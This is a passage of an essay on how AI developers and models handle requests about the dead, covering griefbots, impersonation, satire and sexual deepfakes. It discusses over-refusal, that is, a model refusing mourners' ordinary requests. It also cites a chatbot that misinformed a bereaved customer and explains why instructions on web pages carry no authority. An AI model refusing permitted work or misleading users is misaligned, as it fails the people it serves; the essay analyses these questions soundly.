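Users can copy and delete their conversations, and providers need explicit consent to share them unless the law provides otherwise. A company that closes must give notice, in advance if it can. If the engineer's mother lived in China, she could therefore keep a record of what the griefbot had generated. But nothing in the summary would require the company to keep the griefbot running or hand it over. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. A large company could easily afford that, but the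 authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

These rules protect the user far better than the data donor. Providers must obtain their training data lawfully and respect other people's rights, but none of the duties listed by Latham & Watkins requires a company to ask whether the dead person agreed. China's separate draft rules on digital humans would probably require a company to get permission from the relatives, but the relative who gives it will often be the customer.

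## Who bears these duties, and how should a model weigh them in a particular request?

China's rules on human-like chatbots place every duty on the company that provides the service. If a griefbot keeps a widow talking when she wants to leave, the authorities can fine the provider. But people complain that a chatbot lied about their father, and developers write long documents telling their models how to treat people, as though the model itself might owe something to the ferry engineer or his wife.

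### Can an AI system owe anything?

Many philosophers hold that only moral agents have duties, and that a moral agent has to understand what it is doing. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms aren't moral agents because they can't feel pain or pleasure, and only a being that can feel them can understand what it means to cause them. On this view, a chatbot can generate "I'm sorry for your loss" without understanding that anyone has lost anything, so it can't fail the engineer's wife in the way a callous neighbour could.

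The argument that AI systems can themselves have duties starts from what they can do. If a user shares a draft death notice and mentions that the dead man's mother hasn't heard the news, a good model will suggest waiting. If the user adds that she was at the bedside, the model will drop the suggestion, and it can give reasons for either answer that a reader can criticise. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can do good or evil without having mental states, so people can hold it to a standard even if blaming it would make no sense. Similarly, most people agree that a company has duties because it can take account of reasons and act on them, even though nobody thinks it feels pain.

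The comparison with a company falls a little short, because a company consists of people who know what grief is, and Véliz could say that it gets its moral understanding from them. A model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about grief, but the two sides disagree about whether that amounts to understanding.

Having duties is also different from being owed them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic considers it possible that its model Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". A being with moral status can be wronged by others, but it need not have duties. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but no duties. So if Claude turned out to be conscious, Véliz's objection would be much weaker, but it would not follow that Claude owes the dead anything.

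We can decide who answers for a chatbot's mistake without settling whether chatbots have duties. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt to buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy didn't allow late claims. It suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling doesn't prove that chatbots have no duties, but it shows a problem with letting companies transfer their own duties to software. A chatbot owns nothing, so Moffatt couldn't have collected any money from it.

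On the practical view, developers bear the duty and fulfil it through how the model behaves. They can't review every answer, so they have to decide in advance how the model will handle different types of request. A hospital does something similar when it trains receptionists not to discuss dead patients. But a receptionist also has a conscience, which may catch a case the training left out. If a model has none, its developer has to foresee more, so anyone who doubts that AI systems can have duties should expect more of the companies that build them.

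OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes a version of this view. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but calls this "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. Anthropic relies more on the model's character, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast between the two companies has probably grown. Under either approach, saying that a model should refuse a request can mean that its developer should have built it to refuse.

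### Users and platforms

A developer can't know everything that matters about a request. The man who faked the treasurer's confession knew that she was dead, that she was honest and that her old colleagues would hear the clip, while the voice-cloning service had only some recordings of a woman talking about accounts. Whoever knows such things has the first duty to act on them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) make a similar point when they call the company's rules "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

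OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells them to assume that users have the right to supply whatever material they supply. This assumption is convenient for the company, but it is sensible when a daughter pastes in her mother's letters, and checking it would be insulting. It is much less sensible for a service that turns a stranger's recordings into a voice. Such a service could at least ask whose voice it is and whether that person is alive.

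Platforms host and spread what users make, and they are usually the first to hear complaints. Character.AI, for example, lets users build chatbots for other people to talk to. In October 2024 an automated alert told Drew Crecente that his daughter Jennifer had a profile there. A former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Somebody had used her name and yearbook photograph for a chatbot described as a video game journalist, her uncle's profession. After her uncle complained publicly, the company removed the chatbot, saying it broke the rule against impersonation.

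Later that month The Telegraph found Character.AI chatbots imitating Molly Russell, who killed herself at 14 after seeing material about self-harm online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered when she was 16. Character.AI deleted them and said it moderated chatbots both proactively and in response to reports. Another teenager, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself at 14 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In March 2025, lawyers for his mother, Megan Garcia, who was already suing the company, found several chatbots imitating him, and the company removed those too.

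Character.AI had a rule against using "someone's name, likeness, or persona without permission", quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*, which compares several companies' terms. But a father, a newspaper and a team of lawyers had to discover the breaches. Sewell's case is the hardest to excuse, because the company knew his name from the lawsuit and could have blocked it with a simple filter. The users who built these chatbots share the blame, though some may have been children themselves. The company let anyone publish a chatbot of a real person within minutes, so it should have expected that someone would eventually make one of a murdered girl.

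### What developers' rules say about the dead

The December 2024 version of Google's list of prohibited uses for its generative AI forbids impersonating an individual "(living or dead)" without disclosure in order to deceive. This would cover the treasurer's confession. But the rule protects audiences from deception, so an openly labelled avatar of someone who would have hated the idea doesn't break it.

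OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, don't mention the dead or their relatives. They prohibit using "someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without their consent" if people might mistake it for real. The dead can't consent, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Deepfakes of the deceased* (2025) observes. Read literally, then, the rule bars every misleading likeness of a person who didn't agree to one while alive, which is stricter than most statutes. If "someone" means a living person, the rule doesn't protect the dead at all. OpenAI's past conduct doesn't settle which reading is right, since with Sora it offered to remove likenesses of recently dead public figures when relatives or representatives asked, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*.

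The same document also bans defamation, but in most common-law countries a dead person cannot legally be defamed. Another ban covers political campaigning and lobbying. On its face, it rules out using OpenAI's tools for campaigns like the one in which the Parkland parents sent AI versions of their dead children's voices to Congress, whatever the families or the children wanted.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 forbids models from providing private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available online, and doesn't specify whether "people" includes the dead. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, care, as including attention to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Care is the value that most naturally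 covers bereaved relatives. Press codes are professional norms, so a model that follows the revised Spec should have some reason to hold back a name that the police haven't released.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks for good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", which will often include requests about the dead. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from the new text about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so undermines that person's agency. OpenAI had living users in mind, but the danger is greater with the dead, who can't correct a wrong guess. However, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the models in use don't yet fully follow the Spec.

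Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choosing the best response across all of them. This suits requests about the dead, because a model can rarely tell a widow from someone pretending to be one. A more specific rule matters for griefbots. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the rule forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while it plays another character.

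Other companies' rules mostly depend on permission but don't specify who can give it after a death. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits impersonating another individual without "consent, authorization, or legal right". An heir might be able to provide the last two. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, also requires consent or a legal right. In 2024 it licensed the voices of Judy Garland and James Dean from their estates, so it evidently accepts an estate's permission. xAI's 2025 acceptable-use policy for its Grok models bans pornographic depictions of "persons" and violations of privacy or the right of publicity, but doesn't specify whether the persons must be alive.

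Relatives have a weak position under all these rules because they are usually not part of the conversation. The Decoder explains that Claude weighs instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on it and from users. OpenAI's ranking is similar, and under its 2025 Spec the text of a web page has no authority over the model by default. Suppose the engineer's website had carried a notice forbidding anyone to imitate him. A model shouldn't obey the notice as a command, because then any web page could control it. But the notice is excellent evidence of what he wanted, and a developer should train models to treat it that way.

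### How the factors fit together

Nine factors bear on most requests: whether the content is true, how long ago the person died, their public role, their known wishes, how close the asker was to them, whether the result will be private, how realistic it is, whether it is sexual or violent, and whether the public needs it. A model shouldn't simply add up points for each, because closeness could then outweigh a clear refusal from the dead person, and close relatives are the people most likely to want what that person refused.

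Several of the factors matter only in combination. A realistic imitation of a dead person does little damage in a private joke but a great deal in a public clip that people may take for news. How recently someone died matters less when discussing a politician's voting record, which was always open to criticism, than when naming a woman whose sister hasn't yet heard of the death. A daughter's closeness to her mother gives her good reason to see her mother's letters, but no authority to publish what her mother told a friend.

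The disagreement about posthumous harm affects fewer decisions than one might expect. Let b be the benefit of answering, r the cost to living people, and h the cost to the dead person, if there can be one. A sceptic counts only the living, and so refuses when r > b. A believer refuses when r + h > b. They reach different decisions only when

r < b < r + h

which means that the answer does the living more good than harm, but not by enough to outweigh what it does to the dead. A developer who is unsure can multiply h by the probability that such harm is real. For some requests h is negative. A feature that clears the engineer of causing the fire is good for him on Pitcher's view, as well as being a relief to his wife.

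This weighing leaves out the view that duties can outlast rights. People who hold that view don't think a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal. Once they know that someone refused, they usually stop weighing, unless the living have an urgent need.

A model also has to decide whether to believe claims like "I'm her son", which anyone can type. It is reasonable to accept such a claim when little would go wrong if it were false, and to give it little weight when a liar could use the answer to hurt someone. The claim can therefore be enough for a short private letter but far too little for a realistic public video.

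### A feature on a private person who died last week

A retired school cook died last Thursday, and a neighbour who runs the village newsletter asks a chatbot for 600 words about her. The neighbour supplies the cook's age, her job and the name of her dog. The model searches the web and finds a digitised local newspaper report that the cook went to prison for cheque fraud in 1983.

The model should write the feature from what the neighbour knows, and leave gaps rather than invent a happy childhood. It should also leave out the woman's conviction, which is true and technically public, because she had no public role and readers don't need to know about it. Someone who doubts that the dead can be owed anything would still omit it, since her children may never have known and shouldn't learn about it from a newsletter. Someone who believes the dead are owed something would add that she had spent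 forty years living it down.

If the model leaves out a conviction for fraud, it should not tell the neighbour about the omission, because that would reveal the conviction, and the news may spread through the village.

The two sides differ if she had no family and nobody in the village would be upset. A sceptic about posthumous harm then has little reason to protect her secret and might welcome a livelier article. A believer would still leave it out, as would someone who thinks that people who have served their sentence are entitled to have others stop mentioning their crime. The newsletter loses very little by leaving it out, so a developer who gives posthumous harm even a small probability should side with the believer.

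### Satire of a politician two days dead

A former health minister, known for closing rural hospitals, dies on Sunday. On Tuesday a user asks for a mock eulogy in which the minister arrives at the gates of heaven and learns that her nearest entrance has closed.

The model should write the piece and make it funny. Nobody could mistake it for a report, and it concerns what she did in office. A sceptic counts her family's hurt feelings but finds them too small a reason to silence criticism of her record. A believer may accept that she wanted people to admire her and that the joke slightly frustrates this wish. But she had no right to control the public's verdict on her career, even while she was alive. Her admirers aren't waiting until after the funeral to speak, so the model would be favouring them if it suggested that the user wait.

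The answer could change if the user wants a recording, in the minister's own voice, of her admitting that she knew the closures would kill people. Both sides should object to any version that listeners might take as genuine, because a false confession can still affect investigations and elections two days after a death.

Suppose instead that the user wants jokes about the disease that killed her, for a group chat that her family will never see. Here the sides differ, because a sceptic can find the jokes nasty but can't name a victim, while Barbara Baum Levenbook, who thinks degradation is bad for people in itself, might say that they degrade the minister. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless a user explicitly asks for it, which seems about right for words. A developer that tried to enforce good taste about dead politicians would soon suppress good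 satire along with bad.

### A reply in a late mother's voice

A woman writes that her mother, who died in March, called everyone "duck" and always worried about money. She asks what her mother would have said about her new job.

The model should answer in text, in the mother's manner. Nobody else will read the reply, the daughter chose the material, and a single reply is closer to a note the daughter might have written herself than to a griefbot she talks to every night. A sceptic sees a benefit and hardly any harm, and a believer agrees unless the mother would have minded. The 2025 Spec required OpenAI's models to speak only in preset voices, so ChatGPT was not supposed to reproduce her mother's voice.

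Suppose the daughter then types, "Is that really you, Mum?" She may be playing along, or she may half mean it. The constitution's rule depends on whether she is asking sincerely, which is hard to judge from five words. When in doubt, the model should briefly break character and make clear that it is an AI. She loses nothing she should want to keep if she was sincere, and she can go straight back to the game if she was playing.

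If an eight-year-old asks a model to play her dead mother, it should decline, since children of that age may still be learning that death is permanent. It could instead help her write a letter to her mother, or suggest that she ask her father for a story about her mother. People can agree on this whether or not they think the dead are owed anything, because the child's interests are enough to decide it.

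They disagree when the daughter adds that her mother left a note forbidding anyone to imitate her in any way. James Stacey Taylor, who denies that anything after a death can wrong the person who died, would consider only whether the reply helps the daughter, which it might. Someone who thinks the mother's right to refuse still creates a duty after her death would decline, and could offer instead to help the daughter describe, in her own words, how her mother used to react to good news. The model should follow the note. But if the daughter only says "she'd have hated all this AI stuff", she is describing her mother's tastes, which is well short of reporting a refusal. A model that treats every such remark as binding would turn away many people who are only being honest about their parents.

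### A murdered child narrating the crime

A user names a child and asks for a realistic video in which she looks into the camera and describes how two men killed her last year.

The model should refuse, and the sceptic has the simpler argument for refusing. The girl's parents would probably see the clip, which would be agony for them, and viewers would gain nothing that they couldn't get from a report of the trial. Believers in posthumous harm agree that the model should refuse, but they may have trouble explaining how the clip harms the girl. A child of two, the age at which James Bulger died, has no wishes about how people will remember him, so a theory that locates posthumous harm in frustrated desires has little basis for saying he is harmed. Levenbook's view explains the harm better, because it can count the use of his face as degrading whether or not he could have had an opinion about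 it.

Now suppose the user says he is the girl's father and wants the video for a campaign. If he is telling the truth, the strongest objection, the pain it would cause him, largely disappears, though the girl's mother may still object. If he is lying, the model will have made what her parents would dread most if it complies. The model can't tell which is true, so it should refuse him too and offer to help with a film in which he speaks for himself. A company that wants to serve real parents could check their identity outside the conversation. OpenAI already grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules, though it doesn't list bereaved families among them.

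A museum might ask a model to write lines for a child murdered in 1880, so that she narrates her own death. Nobody still grieves for her, so someone who doubts that we owe the dead anything may see no reason to refuse. Someone who believes we do may still dislike making a spectacle of her. Both should want the museum to use the evidence from the inquest and to tell visitors who wrote her lines.

### A sexual image of a dead woman

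The request names a woman who died last month and comes with photographs from her social media accounts.

A model should not fulfil any version of this request on the user's word alone. OpenAI's policies ban "non-consensual intimate content", and in the 2025 Spec the company promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes even while it considered allowing more erotica. People who doubt that the dead can be degraded can still support the refusal for the sake of her children and of living women, and those who believe it is possible can support it for her own sake as well. If the person was a child when she died, the 2025 Spec's absolute ban on sexual content involving minors also applies, and no claim by a user or business can lift it.

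Sceptics about duties to the dead come closest to disagreeing with believers when a widower asks for a private image of his late wife. If he is honest and nobody else ever sees it, a sceptic may find no victim. A believer will ask what she would have wanted, and she may not have minded. But a stalker or an abusive former husband would send the same message. The harm to the women in those cases and their families is grave, and an honest widower loses fairly little if the model refuses, so a sceptic has good reason to support a general rule against making these images, even if it occasionally disappoints an honest widower.

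The objection is to a realistic sexual likeness of a particular woman who never agreed to it. It should not stop a model from discussing a nude painting of Cleopatra or helping a biographer write about a dead novelist's love affairs.

### The cost of refusing too much

Developers usually hear about answers their model shouldn't have given. Hardly anyone writes to a newspaper because a chatbot wouldn't help with a eulogy. Because complaints are skewed in this way, a company that responds to them can easily make its model too cautious about everything connected with death.

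Excessive caution would hurt mourners. A man may want help telling the congregation, truthfully and without shame, that his brother died of an overdose. Someone whose mother killed herself may need to write about it for the family. If the model responds to a mention of drugs or suicide with only a helpline number, it treats the most important fact about the death as unmentionable. It should watch for signs that the writer is in danger, but grief alone is not one. The Decoder quotes the constitution's criticism of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", and a newly bereaved person has less patience for such advice than most.

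Historians have a different problem, because much of their material is private, violent or both. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allowed gore in appropriate historical contexts, and allowed models to translate or summarise private material that users supplied. A researcher who uploads a nurse's diary from 1918 needs both exceptions to get the names of the soldiers and their wounds. But the ban on giving out private information has no end date, unlike the American rule on medical records, which lapses fifty years after a death. If a model protected those soldiers, who are all dead, as it would a living patient, the researcher could learn less from an AI system than from the archive's reading room. Developers should write into their rules that privacy protection weakens with time after a death, even if they can't agree on a number of years.

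Refusals may not protect the dead. A user who can't get a comic sketch about a dead minister from a careful company can get one, along with a fake confession, from an unfiltered model with downloadable weights. This is a poor argument for making sexual images of the dead, since a company shouldn't do something vile merely because others will, but it is a much better argument for helping in borderline cases. A mourner who is refused a letter in her mother's voice may turn to a service that sends her emails pleading with her to come back.

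Often the best response is to do most of what the user asked. A model can write the newsletter feature without mentioning the conviction, and it can make the father a film in his own words. If a granddaughter uploads her grandfather's wartime letters and asks for a reply from him explaining why he never spoke of the camp, the model could first show her the three letters in which he comes closest to explaining it. If she still wants a reply, the model could write one and mark the sentences taken from his letters, so that her children can tell which ones he wrote.
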